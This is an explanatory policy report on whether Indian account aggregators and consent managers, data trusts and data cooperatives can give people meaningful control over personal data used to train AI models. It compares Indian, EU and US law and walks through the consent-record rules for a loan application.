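# Can consent managers, account aggregators and data trusts give people a meaningful say over AI training data?

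## How AI training uses personal data, and what a consent intermediary does

A consent intermediary is an organisation that gives, records, carries, withdraws or negotiates permission to use data on behalf of the people the data is about. Account aggregators and consent managers, both created by Indian regulation, are two kinds. Data trusts and data cooperatives, which grew mostly out of academic and activist proposals in Europe and North America, are two others. Few were designed with AI in mind. An account aggregator, for example, lets someone who wants a loan show the lender statements from another bank. But AI developers also want personal data, and governments have started to connect intermediaries with AI. In autumn 2026 India opened registration for consent managers and published a separate framework for AI training. The UK government argued in its consultation paper *Empowering people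 through data intermediaries* (2026) that intermediaries could let people share their data with researchers and AI services on their own terms, but conceded that few people know such services exist.

Whether a consent intermediary can give anyone a say over AI training depends first on how the trainer gets the data.

### How personal data gets into a model

An AI model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. In training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, developers of large general-purpose models first collect and filter data. They then spend weeks or months on pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Post-training refines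 the model with more specific material, such as worked examples and people's ratings of answers.

A trained model does not contain a separate file for each person whose data was used to train it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its user help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that a model does not store text the way a database does. But models can still reproduce some of their training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers extracted memorised passages from ChatGPT, some of which contained personal information.

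The personal data used to train AI comes from four sources: scraped web pages, conversations with AI services, records that institutions hold, and material that people supply for payment or on request.

Developers scrape the web with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find, and also use archives scraped by others, such as the one maintained by the non-profit Common Crawl. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists both sources, with crawled material from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. To see what personal information such scraping collects, Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 12.8 million items from CommonPool, a public research dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. They used software to flag likely personal information, then checked the flagged items by hand, and found credit card and passport numbers. Extrapolating from this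 sample, a thousandth of the data, they estimated that the full dataset holds at least 136,000 images of people's résumés, and that the face-blurring tool supplied by the curators missed at least 100 million images of real faces. These estimates are, if anything, low, because the software misses personal information that doesn't fit its patterns and the audit focused on English text.

Of the ways personal data reaches AI training, chatbot conversations are the one most users could in principle know about. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. They could not be certain because the policies often state only that a company "may" use chats, which the researchers took as an admission unless the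 company ruled the practice out. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Business customers' chats are usually not used for training by default. Chats can also reveal more than a form would. For example, a conversation about HIV treatment might record how someone caught the virus as well as the fact that they have it.

Banks, hospitals and other institutions hold records that never appear on the open web. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that the online bank Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records in 111 countries. The events include card payments, trades and movements through the app. The models' uses include credit scoring and fraud detection. In health care, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models called Comet, trained on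 the records of 118 million patients by a team mostly from Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records. Both papers report using de-identified data. *EventGPT* (2026), which describes a similar model for consumer lending, lists others at Nubank and Visa, and one that Starling Bank plans to deploy in 2027.

Finally, some data comes from people who know they are contributing it. Developers commission some of this data. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals who created examples of office work for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic names crowd workers among its sources. Some projects ask people to donate data instead. The University of Southampton, for instance, is developing a trust through which people can give health data and accounts of pregnancy loss to research.

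The web is the largest source of training data for large general models. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra, a token being a word or a piece of one, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports the same range for Claude Opus 5. Revolut's dataset has 207 billion tokens and Comet's has 151 billion, each at most about 2 per cent of that, although a token in a bank record represents something different from a token of prose. Conversations and commissioned material probably influence general models more than their volume suggests, because developers use post-training to shape how a model answers. In specialised models, personal records matter most. Waxler and colleagues started Comet from random weights, so whatever it encodes about illness came from patients' records.

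Nobody outside the companies can give exact shares. European law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the official template asks for more detail on some sources than on others. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains this as a way to protect trade secrets. The OpenAI and Anthropic summaries give total sizes for text and images but no breakdown by source. Both also mention private datasets from third parties without naming them, so institutional records may well be used to train general models too. At its latest count, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 80 summaries and judged that 46 other models lacked one. Its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the summary for GPT-6 Astra a D+ for usefulness.

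### Four kinds of intermediary

The main kinds of consent intermediary differ in who acts for the person, whether the intermediary holds the data, and whether it can bargain over terms or only pass on the person's yes or no.

| Intermediary | Who acts for the person | Holds the data? | Permission or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account aggregator | A company with a licence from India's central bank | No. It passes financial records between institutions without reading them | Permission |
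| Consent manager | A company on the register under India's data protection law | No. It keeps track of consents given to many organisations | Permission |
| Data trust | Trustees with a duty to act in the contributors' interest | Sometimes. Trustees may hold the data, or only rights over it | Bargaining |
| Data cooperative | An organisation that its members own | Often, as a pool of members' data | Bargaining |

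The account aggregator is the most tightly defined of the four. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) regulates it as a type of finance company under directions of November 2025. The consent manager has a wider remit, since it can cover any organisation that asks for consent, not only financial ones. It is unrelated to the cookie-banner software that vendors sell under a similar name. The most similar intermediary in the British consultation is the "personal information management system". The consultation's example is Smarter Contracts, a service through which a person grants or revokes permissions one at a time.

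"Data trust" is a looser term. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, traces its stricter meaning to English trust law, in which a trustee manages assets for a named beneficiary and has a fiduciary duty to put that beneficiary's interests first. But the Johns Hopkins Medicine Data Trust, one of the few working examples Duncan gives, governs how a hospital network shares information internally and with partners. Some scholars suspect that other projects chose the word "trust" because it sounds trustworthy. A trust in the strict sense also only works if people can hand over their legal rights to someone else. In Britain, it is unclear whether they can do this for several rights, including access and portability, and companies cite that ambiguity when they turn intermediaries away.

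Cooperatives vary too. Driver's Seat, which belongs to gig workers, pools data from ride-hailing and delivery drivers so they can see when and where work pays best. Salus Coop in Barcelona supports non-commercial health research. British officials reserve "cooperative" for groups that do not pool data for money and call those that sell it "data unions". Duncan uses "union" mainly for bodies that hope to confront the platforms as a labour union would. A cooperative differs from a trust in that its members own it, whatever it does with the proceeds.

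Whether an intermediary can only handle permissions or can also bargain matters more than what it is called. In a permission system, the requester writes the terms and the person accepts or declines them. Software can make this quick and keep a good record, but the terms stay the same. A trust or cooperative that bargains can change them. It could insist that a developer pay, train only a model for medical research, or delete the data after a year, and could withhold all its members' data if the developer refused. That threat is the core of the economic argument for collectives, because one person's refusal hardly changes a dataset of trillions of tokens.

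An intermediary can bargain without holding data. Duncan describes proposals for brokers that would never control the data but would write limits into contracts as a condition of access. In theory, an intermediary could also bargain for one person rather than a group. In Stanford HAI's *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022), the privacy researcher Jennifer King proposed software that would do this, called a "trusted digital agent". It might let a personalised-medicine service consult someone's genome without giving the company a copy. A large developer seems unlikely to negotiate with such an agent unless the law required it to or many people's agents held out for the same terms.

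### Five tests of a meaningful say

An intermediary gives people a meaningful say over training only if it does well enough on reach, understanding, real choice, effect and voice.

Reach is whether the training data passes through the intermediary at all. One person found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a scraped dataset that preceded CommonPool, and asked for their removal. According to Hong and colleagues, a LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. The records had gone from website to archive to dataset without passing any point where an intermediary could have asked the patient for consent, so a well-designed consent screen elsewhere would have made no difference. Reach can also fail on the institutional route. Revolut trained its models on its own users' histories, so an account aggregator, which only moves records between institutions, had no role.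 A consent manager might cover such a case, but only where the law requires the bank to ask for consent.

Understanding means that people know what they are agreeing to. King and colleagues had to read six documents, including four pages of frequently asked questions, to work out how OpenAI used chats, because the main privacy policy left out material facts. Few customers will read that much. An intermediary could help by stating the purpose in one place and in the same form every time, provided the purpose is specific enough to mention training.

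People have a real choice only if they can refuse without losing the service. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), an analysis of user complaints, includes one from a paying ChatGPT subscriber who had to keep chat history on to use the code interpreter, a tool for analysing data. At the time a single setting governed both history and training, so the subscriber could refuse training only by giving up a feature they had paid for. The complaint shows that a product can make people lose a feature if they refuse, but not how many people agreed to training for this reason.

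Effect is whether a person's choice binds the trainer, including after the person withdraws consent. King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps chats for thirty days if the user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Opting out therefore changes what happens to the stored chat, but it does not change a model that has already trained on it. *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (2026) notes that an administrator can delete a record from an ordinary database, but that removing data from a trained model is often infeasible in practice. Companies offer partial substitutes. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* tells users that they can ask the company to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which is a promise about the system's output rather than what its weights encode.

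Voice is people's ability to shape the terms and purposes, beyond accepting or rejecting them. Comet was trained on records from Cosmos, a pool to which 310 health systems contribute. These health systems elect the council that governs the pool, and only contributors may use it. No data trust has approached this scale of collective governance of training data. However, any voice the 118 million patients have in the model's purposes comes through their hospitals.

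### What kinds of evidence bear on these tests

Laws and technical specifications are the best guide to a system's reach (which data it covers) and formal voice (who may set the terms). They are a poor guide to behaviour, because a right can exist for years with hardly anyone using it. Usage records, such as counts of consents given, refused and withdrawn, show some of that behaviour on a large scale, but they don't distinguish people who agreed with the terms from people who approved them only to get a loan. Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they approved, but respondents may misremember or want to sound careful.

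Experiments are better at identifying causes. If researchers show otherwise similar groups different default settings or different numbers of requests, they can attribute the difference in choices to the design, but participants seldom have a loan or a diagnosis at stake. Evidence on bargaining consists largely of case reports on individual trusts and cooperatives, because there is little to count. These reports can establish that a group won terms from a data user or shut down, but founders and funders often write them, and failures are documented less often. To test the effect of withdrawal, researchers try to remove particular data from a trained model and then check it for traces. The results apply most reliably to models that researchers can inspect and retrain, which excludes most of the commercial systems people use.

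## When the law requires a person's permission for AI training

A consent intermediary can manage permissions only where developers have to ask for them, and they don't have to ask for much of the data used in AI training. From May 2027, Indian law will require consent for most of the personal data that companies hold, but not for what people have published themselves. European law generally lets developers train without asking, but gives people a right to object. Most people in the United States have neither a right to be asked nor a right to object.

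### India: consent, with large exclusions

Under India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act* of 2023, a company may process personal data only with the person's consent or for one of a closed list of "legitimate uses". Consent must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for a patient's phone contacts. Even if the patient agrees, the consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the app can provide telemedicine without them. By the same reasoning, if a user consents to a chatbot company processing their questions to answer them, the company could hardly treat that as consent to train on the questions. But it could name training as a separate purpose and ask for consent to it.

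The legitimate uses mostly concern the state and emergencies, such as paying benefits, obeying court orders and treating people in an epidemic. None mentions AI, though two might help a developer. Employers may process workers' data for employment purposes, and the International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* interprets this as allowing many uses of AI in managing staff. A company may also use data that someone has volunteered for a specified purpose, as long as the person hasn't signalled a refusal. People usually type into a chatbot to get an answer, which weakens any argument that they volunteered the text for training. The Act has no general ground for a company's own commercial interests, the ground developers rely on in Europe. So where the Act applies, training will normally need consent.

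India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act doesn't apply to much of what developers scrape. Section 3(c)(ii) excludes personal data that the person has made public, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. The Act's illustration is a blogger who reveals personal details in a post. Because the web is the largest source of text for general models, this exclusion puts more training data beyond a consent manager's reach than any other.

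The scope of the exclusion is uncertain. A scraped page may contain a photo that a friend posted or a phone number from a leak, neither of which was published by the person concerned or by anyone with a legal duty to do so. The International Bar Association's statement that datasets scraped from public web pages and social media profiles fall outside the Act is therefore too broad. The Act also never defines what it means to "cause" data to become public, according to an article in Tech Law Forum, published at the law university NALSAR. It isn't clear, for example, whether someone who speaks at a meeting that others film has done so. In August 2024, a minister told the upper house of Parliament that consent obligations still apply to the scraping of public user data, according to Law School Policy Review (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the text of section 3, which a court would presumably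 follow.

Section 17 exempts processing from the Act if it is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, nobody uses the data to make a decision about the particular person, and the processing meets government standards. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued that November, set those standards. Researchers must, among other things, use no more data than they need and keep it secure. But the Act doesn't define research or limit it to universities. A lender could argue that building a credit-scoring model is exempt research, since it will use the model to make decisions about future applicants rather than the customers whose records trained it. That argument weakens once those customers apply for another loan.

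None of these provisions binds anyone yet. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board and the government's power to make rules |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | The consent requirement, legitimate uses, people's rights, the public-data exclusion and the research exemption |

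Consent managers can register about six months before companies have to ask for the consent that consent managers will handle. Until May 2027, rules from 2011 require companies to get written consent for sensitive information such as medical records and bank details, but not for ordinary chats. If someone consented before that date, a company may keep using their data unless they withdraw consent, but will have to send them a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable.

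The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, wants AI training taken out of the Act. Nagar's *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training* (2025) reports that in August 2025 IAMAI told the ministry that developers could not feasibly check whether each person in a public dataset had published the data voluntarily. The Week's *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges* (2025) explains that data published under a legal duty also resurfaces on other sites. IAMAI asked for an amendment on public data and, in the meantime, an exemption for companies that process personal data "solely for training or fine-tuning of AI models", according to its release, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Allow Publicly Available Personal Data For AI Use*. As worded, the exemption is much wider than the problem IAMAI described, because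 it isn't limited to public data and would also cover private chats and hospital records. Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* notes that the telecoms company Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment held different views from IAMAI's.

The government could grant the exemption without going back to Parliament, because section 17 lets it exempt classes of companies from any provision of the Act by notification during the first five years. There is no sign that it has done so. The rules it issued three months after IAMAI's request contain no exemption for AI training. Guidance written after those rules by the Indian law firm King Stubb & Kasiva still advises developers to work out whether their data is personal and whether an exemption applies, which suggests that training is not already exempt.

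### The European Union: a right to object

Consent is one of six grounds for processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Developers usually rely on another, "legitimate interests". To do so, a developer must identify a lawful interest and show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest and that people's interests and rights don't outweigh it. People can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

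The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, at the Irish regulator's request. The EDPB (2024) accepted that legitimate interests can justify training systems such as a conversational assistant or a fraud detector, but it did not approve any developer's practice in advance. A developer fails the second step if it could reach the same goal with less personal data, or none. The third step depends largely on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data is online. A developer can improve its case with measures that the GDPR does not already require, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason or leaving a gap between announcing the training and starting it.

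The Board also considered what happens after unlawful training. Regulators can order a company to delete the data or even the model. But if a model is anonymous, meaning the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. An objection made after training may then have no effect. Whether real models meet that standard is partly a technical question.

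German judges applied the test to Meta in 2025. The company had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU unless they objected. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, and on 23 May the court refused. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no milder method would have worked as well, because training needed too much data to anonymise all of it reliably. In weighing that interest against users' rights, they credited Meta for using only posts that were already public, removing identifiers such as full names and email addresses, and letting users object or make their posts private.

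Sensitive data was the harder issue. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. There is an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, such as a public post about their own illness, but it doesn't cover people whose illness a relative mentions. The court held that, for these people, the prohibition takes effect only when they ask Meta to remove the data, because Meta was not deliberately looking for such material. This makes the prohibition work much like an opt-out, which people can't use if they don't know about the relative's post. The ruling came from one regional court, after a summary examination in emergency proceedings. Other courts may disagree, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question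 across the EU.

Legislators may be the first to settle whether AI training requires consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding rules on AI training to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. (The package's amendments to the AI Act are a separate law, in force since July 2026.) The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the new Article 88 bis in the Council's text, which lets developers rely on legitimate interests instead of consent to build and run AI systems. The balancing test and the right to object remain. Sensitive data may be present in training data only incidentally. A company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

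The Council's text on the right to object looks weaker than the Commission's. The Commission wanted an unconditional right, whereas the Council refers to the existing Article 21, which requires people to give reasons connected with their own situation. Another new article concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't work out who the people are. If a hospital sent coded records to a developer that couldn't identify the patients, they could object only to the hospital.

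The privacy group noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, argues that training would become lawful automatically and that the safeguards add nothing to existing law. The criticism of the safeguards is fair, since the Council mostly refers to rights that people already have, but the claim that training would automatically be lawful goes too far. On Cornelißen's reading, a company could still fail the balancing test, although it would be harder for a regulator to rule against an activity that the statute names. By contrast, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports both the new legal basis for AI and the exception for incidental sensitive data.

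As of early December 2026, none of this is law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany wanted an impact assessment and has pushed for looser rules elsewhere in the package, so its vote hardly signals support for consent. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and only then can negotiations between the institutions begin. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) quotes one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, as rejecting any compromise on data protection, and the other, the conservative Aura Salla, as calling for real deregulation. They also have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

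### The United States: disclosure and limited opt-outs

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, which typically let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. The opt-outs usually don't cover a company training a model on its own users' data, because that is neither a sale nor targeted advertising. The laws also exclude publicly available information. Most require consent before a company processes sensitive data such as a health diagnosis, although California instead lets people limit how such data is used. On AI training specifically, states have mainly required disclosure, which doesn't give people a right to refuse. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and since July 2026 Connecticut has required companies to state in their privacy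 notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

### One person's data under three legal systems

Suppose a woman with diabetes writes a public post about her diagnosis, asks a chatbot about her diet and has a record at a private hospital. A developer wants to use the post, the chat and the record for training.

| | India, from May 2027 | European Union, current law | United States |
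|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Neither: the DPDP Act does not apply | Right to object | Neither |
| Chatbot conversation | Consent | Right to object in general, but arguably consent for the health details | Usually neither, but many states require consent for the health details |
| Hospital record | Consent, unless the research exemption applies | Explicit consent, unless a research or health law permits the use | Written authorisation, with exceptions; neither once the hospital has de-identified the record |

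The public post shows how differently Indian and European law treat data that needs no consent. In Europe the GDPR still applies to her post, so she can ask what a company holds, object and request deletion. In India she has none of these rights over the post, because the exclusion removes it from the whole Act. If a friend had written the post about her, Indian law would require her consent, but a developer looking at the page would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

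Her hospital record has the strongest protection on paper, but de-identification weakens that protection everywhere. The makers of the medical model Comet and of Revolut's models both reported using it. In the United States, a hospital can share records without asking patients if it removes 18 kinds of identifier or gets an expert to certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. Indian law applies only to data about an identifiable person, though a hospital there may need consent to de-identify the records, since no legitimate use under that law obviously covers it. From 2029, the EU's European Health Data Space regulation will let developers apply to a public body for access to health records, including to train algorithms, and patients will have a right to opt out but no right to be asked first.

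The table sets out legal duties, but legal analysis cannot show whether companies comply with them. Outsiders also cannot tell from developers' public summaries whether a company left out the posts of people who objected. Finding out takes an audit, a regulator with access to the data, or a leak. Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches of the GDPR. In India, training without consent would probably fall under a general maximum penalty of 500 million rupees, which a large developer could easily afford.

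### Would an opt-in rule work?

Supporters of opt-in argue that a right to object helps only people who know that a company has their data. As noyb points out, the Council's text would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, as well as messages they wrote decades ago. Each of them would have to find every developer and object separately. Supporters also argue that people publish things for particular audiences, and the Tech Law Forum article criticises the Indian exclusion for treating all public disclosures alike. Someone who posts in a support group about miscarriage has not obviously agreed to help build a commercial product. In November 2026 a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies argued more broadly that the omnibus would weaken fundamental rights in the name of simplification, in an appeal to legislators published by LDH (*Un an plus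 tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

The main objection to requiring permission is that developers have no way to ask the people in a scraped dataset. A web archive has no contact details for most of the people it mentions. To get their consent, a developer would first have to identify them, which would mean collecting more personal data than it does now. Most would never answer, and an opt-in rule treats silence as refusal. The remaining data would be a small and probably unrepresentative part of the web. Developers could not realistically remove all personal data instead, judging by how much the filters missed in CommonPool, a public image dataset.

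This reply is persuasive for scraped data but not for the other two kinds in the example. A chatbot company can reach its users every time they log in. In 2025 Anthropic asked all of its consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to allow it. An opt-in rule would only have required the company to leave the switch off. Hospitals also know who their patients are. The case against opt-in there is that contacting millions of former patients would be expensive, and that those who agreed might differ medically from those who didn't, which could bias the data.

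Both sides claim to speak for smaller companies. IAMAI maintains that restrictions on public data would hurt start-ups most, while noyb expects the Council's text to benefit mainly the American companies that have already collected the most data. Neither gives figures, but both could be right. Requiring consent for scraped data would hurt new companies most, because they have no users of their own to ask, and the largest platforms would gain most if no one needed consent for chats and posts, because they hold the most of them. A rule that required only companies with a direct relationship to the person to get consent would avoid both problems, and Indian law comes fairly close to it.

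The choice of rule also determines what an intermediary could do. Consent managers in India will have no role in public posts, because the DPDP Act doesn't give people a right to object, which a manager could otherwise exercise for them. In Europe, an intermediary for AI training would mostly pass on people's objections, and the GDPR already allows people to send objections to online services by automated means. Companies have had little reason to build systems that accept these automated objections. The Commission proposed requiring websites to obey browser privacy settings, though only for cookies and tracking, and the Council has removed that requirement. Parliament's committees, however, have added new rules on data intermediation to their draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

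## What the technical rules let a person decide in India

Even where Indian law requires consent, the design of the intermediary limits what a person can decide. An account aggregator lets a bank customer choose which accounts a lender sees and cut off further access. Its rules forbid the lender to use the records for anything the customer didn't agree to, but they don't give the customer an option to accept or refuse AI training. Nobody in the system can see what the lender does with the records after receiving them. A consent manager could offer a separate choice about training, but only for companies that join it.

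Several bodies set the rules for account aggregators. The Reserve Bank of India issues binding Directions. Its technology company, ReBIT, writes the technical specifications, which regulated institutions are expected to adopt under the Directions. Sahamati, an industry association founded in 2019, adds a code of conduct and "fair use" templates that cap what a lender or other data user may request for a given use.

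### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan from a lender that isn't her bank. The lender wants her account history to estimate her income and see what she already owes.

She first registers with an aggregator, which verifies her mobile number and asks banks whether they have accounts under that number. Each bank replies with partly hidden account details, and she links the accounts she may want to share. The aggregator is not allowed to have her banking passwords. The code of conduct that Sahamati (2026) updated in July also bars it from telling the lender which accounts it found.

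The lender then sends the aggregator a consent request that states which records the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long. The aggregator checks the request against the relevant template and rejects it if it exceeds any of the template's limits. Otherwise the shopkeeper sees the request on the aggregator's screen, which the lender may have helped design and may display inside its own app. She selects accounts and approves or rejects the request. Sahamati's *Consent Workflow* describes no step at which she can propose different terms.

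If she approves, the aggregator creates a consent record, signs it digitally and makes it available to the bank and the lender. The lender quotes the record's identification number when it asks for the data, and the bank checks the request against the record before releasing anything, according to ReBIT's *NBFC* (2023), the specification for these exchanges. The lender also supplies an encryption key, which the bank uses to encrypt the statements so that the lender can read them. The aggregator passes the statements on but cannot read them and may not keep a copy.

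The shopkeeper can look up her past consents and the companies that received her data. She can also revoke a consent, in whole or in part. But revocation only stops the lender from fetching more records. A loan application normally involves a single fetch, and revoking the consent afterwards doesn't affect the copy the lender already has. Revocation matters more if the lender grants the loan and has her permission to monitor her accounts, because it may then fetch new records several times a month for years.

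### What the consent record contains

The consent record sets out most precisely what the shopkeeper has agreed to. The table lists the thirteen fields required by an early version of the specification, taken from *RBI AA Swagger*, a copy posted by the software developer itsbalamurali (2019). The last column gives the limits in CT001, Sahamati's published template for loan underwriting (assessing whether to lend).

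| Field | What it records | Limit for a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The customer's identifier at the aggregator | None |
| Data user | The institution that will receive the data | None |
| Purpose | A code and a description | Code 103; "To process borrower's loan application" |
| Consent start | When permission begins | None |
| Consent expiry | When permission ends | At most 1 month of validity |
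| Consent mode | Whether the data user may view, store, query or stream the data | None |
| Fetch type | One fetch or repeated fetches | One fetch |
| Consent types | Profile, account summary or transactions | All three allowed |
| Financial information types | Deposits, shares, insurance and so on | 19 types allowed |
| Data range | The period that the records cover | At most 14 months |
| Data life | How long the data user may keep or use the data | At most 1 month |
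| Frequency | How often repeated fetches may happen | Not applicable |
| Data filter | Conditions such as a minimum transaction amount | None |

Sahamati counts more than fifteen attributes in the current specification. The Reserve Bank also requires an address where the system sends a notice each time someone uses the consent record to get data.

Sahamati explains most of the limits by what lenders need. Lenders analyse trends over thirteen full months, and a fourteenth allows for consent given in the middle of a month. The one-month limits reflect how long underwriting usually takes. If a decision takes longer and newer records are needed, the lender has to ask again.

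Some fields could allow finer choices than the template requires. With the data filter, for example, a bank could send only transactions above 20,000 rupees, so the lender wouldn't see small purchases at a pharmacy or a bar. CT001 doesn't require lenders to use the filter, and it lets them request the applicant's deposits, investments, insurance and tax returns together. The lender fills in these fields before the shopkeeper sees them.

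The purpose codes are much less precise than the dates and amounts. There are five, as Sahamati lists them:

| Code | Official description |
|---|---|
| 101 | Wealth management service |
| 102 | Customer spending patterns, budget or other reportings |
| 103 | Aggregated statement |
| 104 | Explicit consent for monitoring of the accounts |
| 105 | Explicit one-time consent for the accounts |

Few borrowers would recognise "aggregated statement" as a loan assessment, and code 105 describes how often the data is shared but not why. The templates improve on this with a plain-language sentence for the consent screen, which should help people who read it understand why a lender wants the data.

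### Who sets the limits

The limits in CT001 are not law. Sahamati's *Being a Responsible Data User in Wealth-Tech* (2026) calls the templates "community governance standards" and distinguishes them from tools for regulatory compliance. Yet Sahamati's *Common FAQs on Fair Use Template Library* says the limits are mandatory. The two descriptions are compatible because aggregators agreed to check requests against the templates from 1 June 2025 and to reject any that exceed the limits. A lender would break no law by asking for three years of statements, but its request should fail.

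If no template fits a new use, a data user can propose a new template and proceed in the meantime, while aggregators treat its requests as exceptions, according to Sahamati's *FIU Adoption of Fair Use Framework for AA* (2025).

The templates have nonetheless tightened the terms considerably. Sahamati's *Defining Fair Use in the Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2024) compares requests from personal finance apps before and after their template:

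| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches | About 240 a month | At most 45 a month |
| Bank records covered | 24 months | At most 13 months |
| Validity of consent | 1 to 5 years | At most 1 year |
| Data life | Up to 10 years | At most 1 month |

These are Sahamati's own figures for a single type of use, and it presents them as an example of its success. They still show how little the Reserve Bank's rules alone restricted. An app could ask to use someone's bank records for ten years, and the current Directions set no maximum either. For loan monitoring, consent used to last as long as the loan, and unusually long consents went unchecked. Sahamati (2025) acknowledged this when it capped consent at five years for monitoring and eight for collecting overdue debts.

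Data users proposed most of these limits themselves, through councils that Sahamati convened. The lending council had 25 participants in May 2025. Sahamati's description of its governance lists aggregators, data holders, data users and technology providers, but not customers or groups that represent them. The system therefore does poorly on the test of voice, even where its terms are reasonable. A lender can argue in a council that it needs fourteen months of records, but a borrower who thinks six months are enough can only reject the request.

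Rejecting the request may also mean going without the loan. Sahamati requires clearly labelled buttons for accepting and rejecting, and its 2024 examples of bad practice include a screen that treated ten seconds of inactivity as consent and another that collected two consents with one button. But the Directions don't oblige a lender to consider an applicant who withholds the data, or to accept paper statements instead. Sahamati also has a template that financial firms can use to check the finances of employees and vendors, and employees could feel more pressure to agree than loan applicants do.

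### If the lender trains a model on the records

Suppose the lender wants to use the shopkeeper's statements to train a model that will score future applicants. None of the five purpose codes or the fifteen templates in Sahamati's library mentions model training.

The rules do forbid the lender to treat her consent as covering model training. Under paragraph 28 of the Directions, a data user may not use the information "except as may be specified in the consent artefact" (the official name for the consent record). Her record specifies the processing of her own application. Sahamati's code treats deciding on a loan and monitoring the same loan as two purposes that need separate consents. Training a model to assess other people is further from her application than monitoring her own repayments, so it would be hard for the lender to argue that training is part of underwriting on the grounds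 that it needs a model to assess her.

The lender also cannot get around the consent record with a broader clause elsewhere. In *Fair Use Explained*, a presentation to investment firms, Srikanta told data users not to let privacy policies or disclaimers override the consent given through an aggregator. Sahamati's code also bars them from seeking a second consent that expands the purpose of data they have already obtained. So even if the shopkeeper were happy for the lender to train on her statements, the lender would have to make a new request through the aggregator, probably under a new template.

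General AI developers have even less access to this data, because only companies registered with a financial regulator can be data users. Sahamati's code excludes even a regulated lender's parent company if the parent is not itself regulated. Realistically, the companies that could train AI on this data are therefore banks, insurers and investment firms building financial models.

The one-month data life is another obstacle to training. To train a model that predicts default, a lender needs to know which past borrowers repaid, and it usually takes much longer than a month to find out. By then the lender is no longer allowed to use the statements, though it will probably still have them. The 2019 specification described data life as how long a data user may store the data. In Sahamati's code, it means how long the data user may use the data, and the code calls only for a "soft delete" afterwards,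 because other laws may require lenders to keep records. The lender can therefore lawfully keep the shopkeeper's fourteen months of transactions for years, and only its own controls keep them out of a training set.

A lender could also calculate her average income and the volatility of her balance before the month is over, then discard the statements and keep the results. Sahamati's deletion rule applies to "raw data", so it doesn't clearly cover these figures. Paragraph 28 probably does cover them if they are for a training set, because calculating them would already use her information for a purpose she didn't approve. If the lender removed her name first, it might argue that the figures were no longer her financial information, and the Directions don't discuss de-identified data.

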